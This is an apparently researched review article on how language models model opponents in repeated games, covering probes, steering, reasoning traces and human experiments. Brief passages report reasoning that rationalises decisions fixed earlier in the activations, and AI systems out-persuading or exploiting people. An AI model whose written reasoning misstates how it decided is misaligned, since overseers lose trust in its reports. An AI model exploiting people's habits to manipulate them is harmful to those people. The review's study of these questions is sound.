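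Asking GPT-5.4 to report the opponent's belief didn't clearly improve its forecasts either. Their error was 0.064 when it reported only the opponent's next action and 0.059 when it also reported the belief, a difference that could easily be chance. Regret was almost unchanged. A separate program had an error of only 0.019 with the same histories, so they contained useful information that GPT-5.4 didn't use. The comparison somewhat favours the program, because it was trained on similar games against these kinds of opponents and GPT-5.4 was not.

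GPT-5.4 had more trouble identifying how its opponent learned than calculating what it would do next. When the prompt gave the bot's exact learning rules, the model updated its own description of the bot's state each round and produced action probabilities within 0.001 of the true value in 52 of 54 cases. The other two cases were missing because it didn't finish one match. Cross and colleagues found much the same with GPT-4o in rock-paper-scissors, where the model could apply most rules when told them but had trouble discovering them.

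These results come from a small number of recorded matches, and the 54 decisions with supplied beliefs come from only six, although the intervals allow for this by keeping the rounds of each match together. The recordings also don't show how the opponent would have reacted to the model's improved moves. A gain of 0.187 points a round would add up to about 9 points over 50 rounds, but in live play the bot would learn from those moves and might reduce the gain.

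### What training improved

Xie and colleagues also trained several versions of Qwen2.5-7B. The results below, including good play and poor predictions, come from different training runs and matches, so they don't all describe a single model.

One version learned from examples of the best reply to the opponent's move. Before this training, the model lost an average of 13.5 points a match to ToM2 as seeker and 14.4 as hider. Afterwards it gained 2.3 as seeker and lost only 1.2 as hider. The improvement is large, but guessing scores 0, so the model may only have learned to be less predictable. Another version also learned to write out the opponent's strategy and next action. It scored better too, but its belief reports were still less accurate than a constant guess (an error of 0.016 against 0.011). The confidence it gave to the opponent's next action was also less accurate than a constant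 guess (0.131 against 0.052).

#### Consistent answers, poor forecasts

In other runs, the researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries several answers and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. In one run, they rewarded accurate probabilities and consistency between the forecast, the stated best reply and the move. Afterwards, each step followed from the one before it in more than 99% of cases. But the forecasts had an average squared error of 0.117, compared with 0.078 for always forecasting 0.5, and they tended to be higher when the true probabilities were lower (a correlation of −0.21). The model lost an average of 4.4 points a match.

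This model had learned the part of the task that doesn't depend on the opponent. A correct reply to a wrong forecast is usually the wrong move, so consistently following forecasts can make results worse. An earlier version from a related run lost 26.3 points a match as a seeker against ToM0, winning about 24% of rounds. Its forecast error was 0.43, and its moves always matched its stated best reply. A seeker that guessed would have won half the rounds. The model probably lost so often because it systematically used either the bad forecasts themselves or the misreading of the history behind them.

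Xie and colleagues suggest a possible reason for the poor forecasts, though they haven't confirmed it. The model kept learning from the same recorded games during the 120 training updates, while its own play was changing. It then faced histories in the new test games that were unlike those it had trained on.

#### A high score against one bot

Another run mainly rewarded correct predictions of the opponent's next action, with smaller rewards for the right reply and the right move. The table shows the final version's average points per match.

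| Opponent | Seeker | Hider |
|---|---|---|
| Win-stay lose-shift | +38.3 | +33.4 |
| ToM2 | +1.0 | +0.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | −8.6 | −17.5 |

The trained model did well against the win-stay lose-shift bot, but alternating is enough to beat that bot, so this result alone doesn't show that the model learned opponent modelling. The same model did no better than guessing against ToM2, which GPT-5.4 beat in both roles. The trained model had picked up something that works against one opponent, but it showed little sign of a general ability to infer what an opponent will do. How much of this came from the training is unknown, because the researchers have no matching scores from before it.

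They gave true and shuffled beliefs to another model trained with reinforcement learning. Switching between the two kinds of belief changed only 62 of its 600 moves, and it chose the best move equally often with both. Unlike GPT-5.4, which clearly benefited from true beliefs, this model occasionally reacted to them but gained nothing. Without the shuffled condition, the number of changed moves would have suggested that the model was making some use of the beliefs.

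#### Forecasts with and without a description

The difference between using information about an opponent and inferring it is clearest in a version of the model trained only to forecast the probability of the opponent's next action. During training, the prompt always described the opponent, including its type, settings and starting state, but the model still had to combine this description with the history. On 540 decisions from new games, its average squared error was 0.012. The error rose to 0.052 when the researchers withheld the description. A constant forecast had an error of 0.059 on a similar set of games, so without the description the model lost most of its advantage over that baseline.

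Part of this increase may come from the unfamiliar prompt, because the model had never seen one without a description. To test whether practice would help, Xie and colleagues continued training two versions of the model, one with the description in every example and the other with it in half of them. On new games without a description, the first version had an error of 0.049 and the second 0.034, about 32% lower. The model can therefore learn to infer some of the missing information. Its forecasts improved against ToM1 and ToM2 but became worse against ToM0, the simplest of the three. Each version comes from a single training run, so another run might give a different result.

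Nobody has yet tested in live play whether these better forecasts earn more points. They may not, because in hide-and-seek a more accurate forecast changes the best reply only if the predicted probability crosses one half.

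## What the model's internal states show about its beliefs

A model may choose its move using information that differs from the forecast it writes down. With an open-weight model, researchers can look for that information in the numbers the model computes while it reads the prompt. Two studies from 2026 did this for play against scripted opponents, and their conclusions seem to conflict. One found that models make poor use of accurate information about the opponent, while the other found that a model usually decides which opponent it faces before it decides on a move.

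### Probes, steering and sentence removal

A language model processes its prompt in layers, and at each layer it represents every word, or piece of a word, as a long list of numbers called activations. To build a probe, researchers record the activations in many games where they know the bot's strategy, then fit a simple formula that predicts the strategy from the activations. If the formula also works on new games, the activations contain information about the strategy, though the model may not use it to choose its moves.

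*The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (Ferraz, Houf and Ferrea, 2026) compares two versions of Qwen2.5, one trained to follow instructions and one not. The two versions made the same choice 96.4% of the time in one-round games, and a probe could identify the move the payoffs favoured from the internal states of either one. But the strength of this internal signal helped predict the choice only in the instruction-trained version, after controlling for the payoffs. The probes could not detect the opponent's incentive in any of the four models in the study.

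In steering, researchers add a multiple of a direction to the model's activations as it runs, without changing the prompt. The direction often comes from a probe, so adding it should make the activations resemble those from a game against a different opponent. If the model's choice shifts as expected, the direction can influence that choice, but it may have little effect during normal play. Steering shifted the preferences of the version of Qwen2.5 without instruction training, even though the same signal had carried almost no information about its ordinary choices.

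Steering can also push a model towards an answer letter instead of changing how it assesses the game. To guard against this, Ferraz and colleagues removed the part of the steering direction that pointed towards the answer letters. The effect then disappeared at layer 79, close to the model's output, but mostly remained at layer 65.

When steering fails to change a model's behaviour, the reason is hard to determine. In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett (2026) found a direction in the internal states of Gemma 3 4B, a small model, that showed whether an earlier gain or loss was still open or already settled, but steering along it didn't reliably change the model's bets. The model may not use this information when betting, or it may use it in a form that the direction misses. Steering also had little effect when they asked the model directly whether the outcome was settled,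 so the direction itself may have been poor. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) reports more success in steering strategic choices. It also finds that models represent their own behaviour and their expectations of others partly separately, so steering along a direction for one may have little effect on the other.

When a model reasons in writing, researchers can delete one sentence and measure how the probabilities of the later words change. A large change shows that the later text depends on the sentence. A small change proves less, because another sentence may contain the same information. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) test a sentence's influence more directly in *Thought Anchors*. They stop the model just before the sentence, let it write the rest 100 times, and compare the final answers with those it reaches when the sentence stays in. They also tried blocking the model's access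 to a sentence while leaving the later text unchanged. The two methods' results correlated only weakly (0.20 on average), partly because blocking access misses influence that passes through other sentences.

### Accurate information about a fixed opponent

In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu tested Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B in repeated games with two moves, A and B. Each opponent chose A with a fixed probability. The researchers drew this probability and the payoffs, which ranged from 0 to 10, at random for each game. The model saw the payoffs and up to 30 earlier rounds, and had to reply with a single letter. In the tests of belief, a program had generated both players' earlier moves. A probe read the model's activations at the end of the prompt. In a separate request, the researchers asked the model to state the opponent's probabilities.

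The probe's estimates were more accurate than the ones the model stated, including when the researchers changed the letters or presented the game as a business decision.

The comparison favours the probe, however, because it learned from 2,600 games with the correct answers, while the model had no such examples. If the opponent has played one round and chosen A, the best estimate of its probability of choosing A is 67%, because every probability between 0 and 1 was equally likely beforehand. The move-counting program described earlier would give this estimate, but a model that reports the observed frequency would give 100%. A probe can learn this correction from its training games, so its better estimates don't prove that the model had computed more than it reported.

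The researchers checked how much of this information could be recovered directly from the record of play. They trained a similar formula on the moves and payoffs, without using the language model. When the opponent's strategy was fixed, this formula did almost as well as the probe, even though it could only add up weighted inputs and working out a frequency requires dividing by the number of rounds. An ordinary move counter might therefore equal or beat the probe. Reading a fixed strategy from the activations shows little more than that the model has kept a rough count.

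A test with two possible opponents gives better evidence that the models identify their opponent. In one prompt, the opponent was a type that chose A either 28% or 63% of the time. The formula trained on the raw record could not distinguish the two types, but a probe on the larger models was right more than 75% of the time, so the models must have at least partly compared the record with the two descriptions. The probe's accuracy fell below 65% when each type used different probabilities in "red" and "blue" rounds. Accuracy was no higher, and sometimes close to chance, when the model had to work out each type's strategy from its payoffs.

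### Updating a belief after each move

With two possible types, Bayes' rule determines exactly how much a player should learn from each move. Let bₜ(z) be the probability of type z after round t, and let π_z(aₜ) be the probability that type z would make the move aₜ. The correct update satisfies

log [bₜ(z) / bₜ(z′)] − log [bₜ₋₁(z) / bₜ₋₁(z′)] = log [π_z(aₜ) / π_z′(aₜ)]

Each move multiplies the odds of one type over the other by the ratio of the move's probability under the first type to its probability under the second. For the A-heavy type, the one above that chooses A 63% of the time, each A multiplies the odds by 0.63/0.28 = 2.25, and each B multiplies them by 0.37/0.72 = 0.51. The last column shows a player whose updates are half as large on the logarithmic scale, so an A multiplies the odds by 1.5.

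| Opponent's move | Odds of the A-heavy type | Correct probability | Probability with half-sized updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| A | 2.25 | 69% | 60% |
| A | 5.06 | 84% | 69% |
| B | 2.60 | 72% | 62% |
| A | 5.85 | 85% | 71% |

Sobotka and colleagues compared the models' updates with the correct ones in 800 games. In the early rounds, Llama's probed updates had about the right direction and size. By round 10, their correlation with the correct updates had fallen to less than half its initial value. They had also become too small, meaning that Llama increasingly under-reacted to new moves, like the player in the last column. The models' stated beliefs also became less consistent with Bayes' rule, though more slowly for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

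Some of the decline in the probed beliefs may come from the probe. The correct log odds keep growing as evidence builds up, and a probe that is accurate for moderate odds may flatten out at extreme ones. This can't explain the decline in stated beliefs.

How much under-reacting lowers a player's score depends on the payoffs. After the four moves in the table, a player who updates correctly gives A a 58% probability, and one whose updates are half as large gives it 53%. If the best reply changes at 50%, both players make the same move.

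Some of the opponent's moves were also easier to read from Llama's activations than others. In round 15, a probe learned to read the first and most recent moves fastest and had the most trouble with those in the middle. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that an opponent could exploit this by cooperating early, misbehaving in the middle and cooperating again at the end. They didn't test this strategy against the models, and a move that is easy to read from the activations doesn't necessarily have more influence on the model's choice.

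### From belief to move

To measure the belief-action gap, the researchers calculated the best response to Llama's probed belief in each of 1,000 games. This response would have earned more than Llama's own play in about 95% of them. Llama's payoff was only 34.4% of the way from the payoff of random choice to the best possible payoff. A model that picked the better move about 67% of the time, regardless of the stakes, would get the same result. Playing the best response to the probed belief would have recovered 96.2% of what Llama lost.

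The 95% figure overstates the problem because it comes from the probabilities the model gave to each letter. A model that gave the better move a probability of 99% would still count as losing a tiny amount. The overall conclusion held when the researchers used only the model's most likely letter, so the gap isn't just a result of using probabilities.

A more serious problem is that many of these games can be played well without any belief about the opponent. When all the payoffs are random, there is an even chance that the same move is the better reply to both A and B, so in about half the games one move is best whatever the opponent does. The paper's own example, described earlier, is such a game. If the models fell short in 95% of games, then in at least 45 of every 100 games they must have fallen short even though they didn't need to know anything about the opponent. Much of the "belief-action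 gap" must therefore come from trouble comparing payoffs or from a bias towards one of the letters.

Llama was biased toward the move labelled A. When A was the best response to its probed belief, it often gave A a probability above 90%. When B was the best response, the probability it gave to B was much lower and varied widely. Listing B before A didn't remove the preference, so it came from the letter, not its position. Reporting results separately for games in which the best move depends on the opponent, and averaging them over both ways of labelling the moves, would show how much of the gap involves beliefs.

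Steering gives some evidence that the probed information affects the models' choices. Sobotka and colleagues steered the activations towards a different opponent strategy, then compared the resulting move probabilities with those from a game in which the opponent had actually played that strategy. Steering brought the two sets of probabilities closer together in around 70% of trials, compared with 50% expected by chance. This figure doesn't measure how large the shifts were. The influence is real but unreliable, and the model may rely more on a related form of the information that the probe's direction only partly captures.

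Writing the probed belief into the prompt had a stronger effect on the models' moves and reduced Llama's letter bias, but it didn't reliably raise payoffs. Xie and colleagues did improve GPT-5.4's choices in hide-and-seek by giving it the opponent's true belief. The results may differ because of the model or the task. In hide-and-seek, the model only has to pick the action the opponent doesn't expect, while in these games it has to weight four payoffs by the probabilities of the opponent's moves.

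Probes could still decode the opponent's strategy from the models' last layers, where the answer forms. In Llama, the opponent's type became much easier to decode around layer 30, and the model's next move became easier to predict between layers 35 and 40. This order is consistent with the model's belief about its opponent influencing its move, but the evidence is only correlational.

Sobotka and colleagues define an internal belief as the most accurate estimate that a simple probe can extract, and they say the model need not use it. On this definition, the gap shows that the models had enough information to play better, but not that they formed a view of the opponent and then disregarded it.

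Sometimes the models played well even though a probe could hardly identify the opponent. When the two opponent types differed only in their payoffs, Llama chose the best response 94% of the time and Qwen3 86%, more often than in the versions where the types were easier to identify. The researchers suggest that the models may have responded to the record of moves without identifying the type. In their example, however, the opponent plays the equilibrium strategy of a zero-sum game, against which both of the model's moves earn the same on average (about 6.4 points against the first type). The percentages therefore depend on how the study scored ties, which may also explain the result.

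GPT-5.4 mini did much better than the open-weight models. Replying correctly to its own stated beliefs would have raised its payoff in only 8.5% of the two-move games, but in 28.1% of the three-move games. The 95% figure should therefore not be taken as typical of current models. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could reason in writing before they answered, had almost no letter bias.

### Belief and choice during written reasoning

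In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B play 250 games of the prisoner's dilemma, 50 against each of five unnamed bots. The games lasted 30 rounds, but the researchers told the model only that there was a 70% chance of another round. After each sentence of the model's reasoning, they cut the text off and asked two multiple-choice questions: which of five types the opponent was, and whether to cooperate or defect. They recorded the probability of each answer. This method forces an answer rather than using a trained probe, and the first question gives the model a list of candidates that the game prompt didn't include.

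| Bot | Identified before reasoning | Identified after reasoning | Probability of best move before | Probability of best move after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 2% | 88% | 0.27 | 0.83 |
| Always defect | 91% | 96% | 0.34 | 0.94 |
| Random | 0% | 26% | 0.32 | 0.87 |
| Grim trigger | 10% | 21% | 0.41 | 0.88 |
| Tit-for-tat | 49% | 51% | 0.71 | 0.35 |

A model can play well without identifying its opponent. Against the random bot, the model gave the best move a probability of 0.87, although it recognised the bot in only 26% of rounds, barely better than guessing among five types. Defection is the best move against both the random bot and the bot that always defects, so confusing the two doesn't change the best move.

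Reasoning improved the model's choices against every bot except tit-for-tat, where it made them much worse. A general shift towards defection would explain most of this pattern, since defection is usually the right move against the other four bots. The probability of defection also rose during reasoning against tit-for-tat, from 0.29 to 0.65. It still ended lower than against the first three bots, so the model responded somewhat to its opponent.

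The table also shows that the model didn't always act on its beliefs. If it had always cooperated after identifying tit-for-tat, the probability of the best move would have been at least 0.51. The actual probability was only 0.35, so the model can have cooperated with a probability of at most about 0.68 in the rounds where it identified tit-for-tat. Some of these defections would have lost it few points. With the prompt's 70% chance of another round, cooperating with tit-for-tat indefinitely is worth 10 points on average, and defecting once before returning to cooperation is worth 9.9. But defecting again when tit-for-tat is about to defect loses 1.1 points, and the probability of the best move doesn't distinguish small losses from large ones.

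### Whether the belief comes first

The model's forced answers about the opponent usually stopped changing well before its forced answers about the move. The table shows how far through the reasoning the answer about the opponent reached its final value in the typical round.

| Bot | Point at which the belief settled |
|---|---|
| Always defect | 29% |
| Always cooperate | 40% |
| Random | 67% |
| Grim trigger | 82% |
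| Tit-for-tat | 88% |

The choice of move settled only 98% of the way through. Tirapongprasert and colleagues also found that, against every bot, changes in the belief predicted later changes in the move better than the reverse. The difference was largest for the bot that always cooperates and smallest for grim trigger.

This order alone does not show that the belief caused the move. The model was prompted to think first about what the opponent was likely to do and then about which action served its long-run interest. A model that follows this instruction will discuss the opponent first, even if the discussion has no effect on its choice. The record of earlier rounds may also influence both the belief and the move, with the effect on the belief appearing sooner.

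The late choice needs checking because a reasoning model can settle on an answer before its written reasoning shows it. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could sometimes read a model's decision to use a software tool from its activations before it had written any reasoning. When they reversed the decision by steering, the written reasoning often justified the new one. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found that the timing depends on the task. On easy questions, forced answers and probes revealed the final answer long before the written reasoning did, while on difficult science questions all three generally improved together. Since forced answers can detect an early decision, the large changes that Tirapongprasert and colleagues recorded suggest that the written reasoning affected the move. A probe trained to predict the final move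 might still find signs of it earlier.

In round 14 of one game against the bot that always cooperates, the model spent ten sentences repeating the prompt, then noted that its opponent had cooperated in almost every round. Removing this sentence changed the predicted wording of later sentences about the opponent. The model's belief about the opponent settled around sentence 34, and a decision to defect followed within about five sentences. This suggests but doesn't establish that the belief led to the decision, because the removal test measured changes in the later text, not in the final move.

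Against tit-for-tat, the model often seemed to reject a correct answer. In 94.6% of the rounds where it settled on the wrong opponent, the right one had been its leading answer at some earlier point. In one example, the model was almost certain of tit-for-tat between about sentences 50 and 67, then looked back at one of its own earlier defections and had abandoned the idea by sentence 75.

The percentage is less striking than it sounds, because the model named tit-for-tat in 49% of rounds before writing any reasoning, and an answer that keeps changing among five types is likely to be right at some point. Interpreting the figure would require knowing how often rounds that ended with the right answer had included a wrong one earlier. Some of the reversals may also not be errors, because after enough mutual defection the ten-round record no longer distinguishes tit-for-tat from the bot that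 always defects.

Tirapongprasert and colleagues also looked for ideas the model didn't write down, using a method that estimates which words the activations at each layer make more likely. In one game against tit-for-tat, words related to "exploit" appeared in this readout 605 tokens (words or pieces of words) before the model wrote the word. Across all the games, words about punishment were less common against the bots that always make the same move than against the other three. The researchers link this to whether the opponent reacts to the model's moves, but the words were most common against the random bot, which never reacts to them. The words may reflect the model's uncertainty more than recognition that its opponent retaliates. The researchers didn't test whether removing these signals would change the model's moves.

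### How both findings could be right

The two experiments differ in almost everything that could affect the result.

| | Answering at once | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B, gpt-oss 20B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B |
| Opponent | Fixed probabilities | Five bots, two of them reactive |
| Payoffs | New random numbers in each game | Always 5, 3, 1 and 0 |
| Belief | Probe or stated probabilities | Forced choice among five types |
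| Main evidence on the move | Payoff lost, effect of steering | Order of belief and move, agreement with the best move |

The conclusions conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measured different things. Sobotka and colleagues measured how much the models gained from available information, and Tirapongprasert and colleagues measured when the belief and the move settled. A belief can come before a move and still influence it only weakly, as the results against tit-for-tat suggest.

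Written reasoning could also strengthen the link between belief and move. A model that answers with one letter has to use its activations both to form a belief from the record and to choose a move based on it. A model that reasons can write the belief down and then read it as part of the prompt. This fits the first study, where models responded more strongly to a belief in the prompt than to steering. But that belief didn't reliably raise their payoffs, so writing it down is probably not enough. The model also has to work out the right reply, which is easier with four familiar payoffs than with new random ones.

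The reasoning model may be worse at using its beliefs than it appears in this game. Defection is the right move for much of the game against most of the five bots, so many wrong beliefs still lead to the right move. Tit-for-tat is the main exception, and the model did worst against it.

An experiment to decide between these explanations should use one model that can answer either immediately or after reasoning, such as Qwen3 32B, and give it the same recorded games in both conditions. Suppose the prompt describes two possible opponents, one that picks A 30% of the time and one that picks it 70% of the time. A record with five As and five Bs fits both equally well. In the reasoning condition, researchers could let the model reason until it names one opponent, replace that sentence with one that names the other, and have the model continue from there 100 times. In the immediate-answer condition,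 they could put the replacement sentence in the prompt and, in a separate test, steer the model's activations towards the same belief.

Each game should come in two versions, one that rewards matching the opponent's move and one that rewards avoiding it. A model that uses the substituted belief should then change its move in opposite directions in the two versions, whereas a habit of defecting or a preference for the letter A would push it the same way in both. Researchers should also swap the original sentence for a paraphrase, to check that the interruption alone doesn't change the move. They could also test whether the move was fixed before the reasoning began, using a probe like the one in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), which predicts a model's final answer from its activations at the end of the prompt.

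If the move follows the replaced belief only when the model reasons, then written reasoning links the belief to the move, and that link is weak when the model answers immediately. If the move follows the belief with and without reasoning, the gap in the first study came mostly from letter bias, difficult payoffs or a poor steering direction. If it follows the belief in neither case, the beliefs in the reasoning study preceded the moves but did not cause them.

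## What play against bots shows about modelling people

An experimenter knows the probability of a bot's next move but not of a person's, so conclusions about people have to rest partly on an inference from bots. The inference is that because some models beat unfamiliar bots by finding regularities in past moves, and people's play has regularities too, these models could exploit people. Its weak point is the assumption that the regularities in people's play are strong and stable enough to use.

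### How a person differs from a bot

People have habits that an opponent could exploit. In rock-paper-scissors, Zheng and colleagues identified some people whose next move depended on the last result, and sorted them into three groups by strategy. Short programs that Wang and colleagues fitted to human games predicted people's moves better than chance.

Human habits are much weaker than the rules in most bot experiments. Suppose a person repeats a winning move half the time and otherwise picks one of the other two moves at random. An opponent who knows this can win 50% of the rounds that follow the person's wins and lose 25%. If the person wins about 100 of 300 rounds, the opponent ends up with about 25 more wins than losses in the rounds that follow. If a bot follows its rule 90% of the time, a player who knows the rule wins about 270 of 300 rounds.

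The habit is also hard to detect. After 12 wins, this person will have repeated the winning move about six times, while someone who chooses at random will have repeated it about four times. But a random player would repeat it six or more times in about 18% of such samples. A model that needs only a few rounds to learn a bot's rule may therefore need a hundred or more to learn a person's habit.

A person may change strategy during play, and training against bots doesn't necessarily prepare a model for an opponent that learns in an unfamiliar way. Xie and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on the right replies to six bots. In hide-and-seek, the trained model roughly broke even with ToM2, the most sophisticated of the six. Against GPT-5.4, it gained 1.9 points a match as seeker but lost 14.7 as hider.

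People may also try to predict an opponent who is predicting them. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, 67 people played the inspection game against a learning program that they believed was a real person. A model in which players consider how their own moves influence the opponent fitted their choices best. Its advantage over a model of random play without learning was only a little more than twice the standard error, so the evidence isn't strong. Wang and colleagues' programs that model human play in rock-paper-scissors don't include this kind of reasoning, so people may use it only in some games.

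Some people also play differently against language models. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) used the beauty contest, in which each player chooses a number and the one closest to a set fraction of the average wins, so a good choice depends on what the others choose. People who found the best strategy in the two-player version were more likely than others to change their play when facing language models. The best strategic reasoners may therefore be the hardest for a model to predict from their play with other people.

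People also differ from bots in their goals. A player can beat a bot by learning the rule that determines its moves, but people may care about things that the payoff table leaves out. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), people made concessions to be fair, while programs that used Bayesian inference pursued the largest gain and often rejected offers. A model that predicted people's bargaining from the behaviour of those programs would get it wrong.

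### When people play against models

In Akata and colleagues' experiment, 195 people played the Battle of the Sexes and the prisoner's dilemma for ten rounds each. The researchers told them the other player might be a person or an artificial agent, but everyone played against GPT-4. One group played against the ordinary version in both games, and the other played against a version that had to predict the person's move before choosing its own.

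In the Battle of the Sexes, people scored about 0.74 points more per round when playing the version that predicted first (95% interval 0.32 to 1.15). A match earned 10 or 7 points, so the gain is slightly less than one extra match in ten rounds. In the prisoner's dilemma, the two players cooperated with each other slightly more often, but people's scores hardly changed.

The extra matches don't show that GPT-4 had learned about the person it was playing. The prompt may have made it yield more often with everyone, and people may have found it easier to coordinate with a partner that yields more. Both players benefit from a match, so people had an incentive to help GPT-4 predict them, whereas in rock-paper-scissors they would have had an incentive to be unpredictable.

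People were also more likely to guess that they were playing a human when the version predicted first. The size of this effect is uncertain because the published estimate of 0.54 lies outside its 95% interval of 0.05 to 0.42. The interval may be a copying error, since the same one is given for joint cooperation.

The human games in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* add little evidence. Ten people each played one match against a fixed strategy, one against a strategy that changed midway, and one against the best-performing language model. People's reported average payoff against the model (3.95 points) is too high for their cooperation rate of 69.1%, which allows at most 3.62. The model's reported payoff against fixed strategies has the same problem. The paper also doesn't report whether the model played differently with different people.

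*Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) reports a much larger experiment with a recent model. Most of the 234 participants played seven prisoner's dilemma games against GPT-5.2, which they knew was an AI, and the rest played other people. After each round, there was an 80% chance of another. Each player earned 30 points if both cooperated and 17 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 37 points and the cooperator earned none.

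| Chance to chat with GPT-5.2 | How often people cooperated | How often GPT-5.2 cooperated in round 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 98–100% |
| Before the first round | 84% | 89–99% |
| Before every round | 85% | 96–100% |

GPT-5.2 made much the same first moves in every condition, so the change in first-round cooperation came from the people. The groups that could chat played in Lancaster and the group that couldn't played in Birmingham, but a difference between the two student populations is unlikely to explain a gap of 35 percentage points.

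The experiment gave people a better chance to learn about GPT-5.2 than it gave GPT-5.2 to learn about them. People remembered all seven games, while the researchers reset the model before each one, so it had about five rounds to learn how its partner played. Without chat, the share of rounds in which both players cooperated rose from 34% in the first three games to 52% in the last three. This could be because people learned that GPT-5.2 usually cooperates, although people also tend to cooperate more as they gain experience with this game.

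GPT-5.2 rarely defected first, so it didn't exploit people who would have cooperated whatever it did. Over a game of average length, defecting throughout scores 185 points against such a person, compared with 150 for cooperating. Against someone who plays grim trigger, defecting throughout scores only 105. GPT-5.2 couldn't distinguish these two kinds of people while both players cooperated, so it could have kept cooperating to avoid the risk of retaliation or out of a fixed habit.

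People also seemed to use different strategies with the model than with other people. When players could chat before every round, Anwar and Georgalos estimate that 40% of people played tit-for-tat against another person and none did against GPT-5.2. Unconditional cooperation was the most common strategy against GPT-5.2, at 40%, compared with 15% against a person. They warn that players defected too rarely to separate these strategies cleanly. The two groups also played in different cities, and those with a human partner had 40 seconds to chat, while those playing GPT-5.2 had 120. If the difference is real, a record of how someone plays with other people could mislead a model about how that person will play with it.

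Unlike a silent bot, a person in a chat can announce a strategy, but the model still has to judge whether the person will follow it. In this experiment, people almost always kept their promises to cooperate, but when a partner defected, they carried out their threats to punish only about half the time. A model that took every threat literally would expect too much retaliation.

No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have let a current model learn one person's habits over many rounds and then measured how much it gained by exploiting them.

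### Two readings of the bot results

Wang and colleagues warn that models that are good at modelling opponents could outmanoeuvre people in strategic interactions such as negotiations. They add that the same ability could make models better partners. Their concern is reasonable, since recent models found several bots' patterns sooner than people did. A system that deals with the same person for months could also collect far more than 300 observations, which would make weak patterns in that person's behaviour easier to detect.

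Their experiment doesn't test this directly, however, because people and models played bots, not each other. The strongest models also won only just over a third of rounds against the hardest bots that learned from their moves. People learn too, but they may be easier to beat because they can't keep exact counts over hundreds of rounds as those bots do.

Negotiating well also takes more than predicting the other side. In the bargaining experiment, the language models negotiated cautiously and accepted most offers, which doesn't outmanoeuvre an opponent, however well a model can predict it. This behaviour may come from the models' training or the prompt, and different instructions could produce a tougher negotiator.

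Xie and colleagues are more cautious about what success against bots means. They point out that their bots' beliefs are "not validated human mental states", so a model could learn to track them without getting better at working out what a person believes. A model could also play well without tracking beliefs. GPT-5.4's reports of its opponents' beliefs were less accurate than making the same guess every time.

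This is a good reason not to describe success against bots as an understanding of people, but it doesn't refute Wang and colleagues' warning. A system that predicts a person's next move from the last few can exploit that person without representing any beliefs. The warning depends on how well models predict people and what the models gain from those predictions. Researchers can measure both without settling whether models have theory of mind.

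### Influence without a model of the person

A model that does badly against bots may still have a strong influence on people. In rock-paper-scissors, a player must commit to one move each round and needs a forecast to choose it well, whereas a model in a conversation can try several arguments. Suppose one argument would persuade 30 people out of 100 and another would persuade 20 of the others. If neither argument weakens the other, a model that gives everyone both will persuade 50 people without knowing which argument works on whom.

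A method that works on people in general may explain the results of Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In text conversations about political issues, AI systems moved people's agreement 4.6 percentage points further than elite debaters did. The systems made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When limited to human message lengths and response times, they made about 12 and were no more persuasive than debaters who had practised against the AI. One explanation the researchers suggest is that making more claims raises the chance that a person hears an argument they are receptive to. The advantage was significant in 45 of the 49 subgroup categories examined, as one would expect from such a method. The systems could also have tailored their arguments to individuals, since they could read each person's replies, but the researchers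 didn't test this.

Poor opponent modelling is therefore not evidence that a system is safe to talk to, because a system may persuade a person without having modelled them.

An experiment could separate the two by changing whose history the model sees. Each person would first play 300 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against a player that chooses at random, which gives the model a record of their habits. They would then play another 100 rounds against the model, which would receive one of three histories:

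| History given to the model | What it can use at the start |
|---|---|
| None | What it already knows about people |
| Another person's 300 rounds | The same, plus an example of how someone plays this game |
| The same person's 300 rounds | The same, plus that person's own habits |

If the model wins more often with the person's own history than with someone else's, the difference measures how much information about that person helped. If it does equally well with both histories, and better than with none, it has probably learned something about people in general. Researchers should look at the early rounds separately, because in all three conditions the model will learn about its opponent during the match, and the person may notice the model's strategy and change their own.

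The same comparison would work for persuasion if researchers replaced the record of moves with transcripts of earlier conversations. In rock-paper-scissors, they could also give each person's history to a simple transition counter. If the counter wins more often than the model, the history contained useful information that the model failed to exploit.
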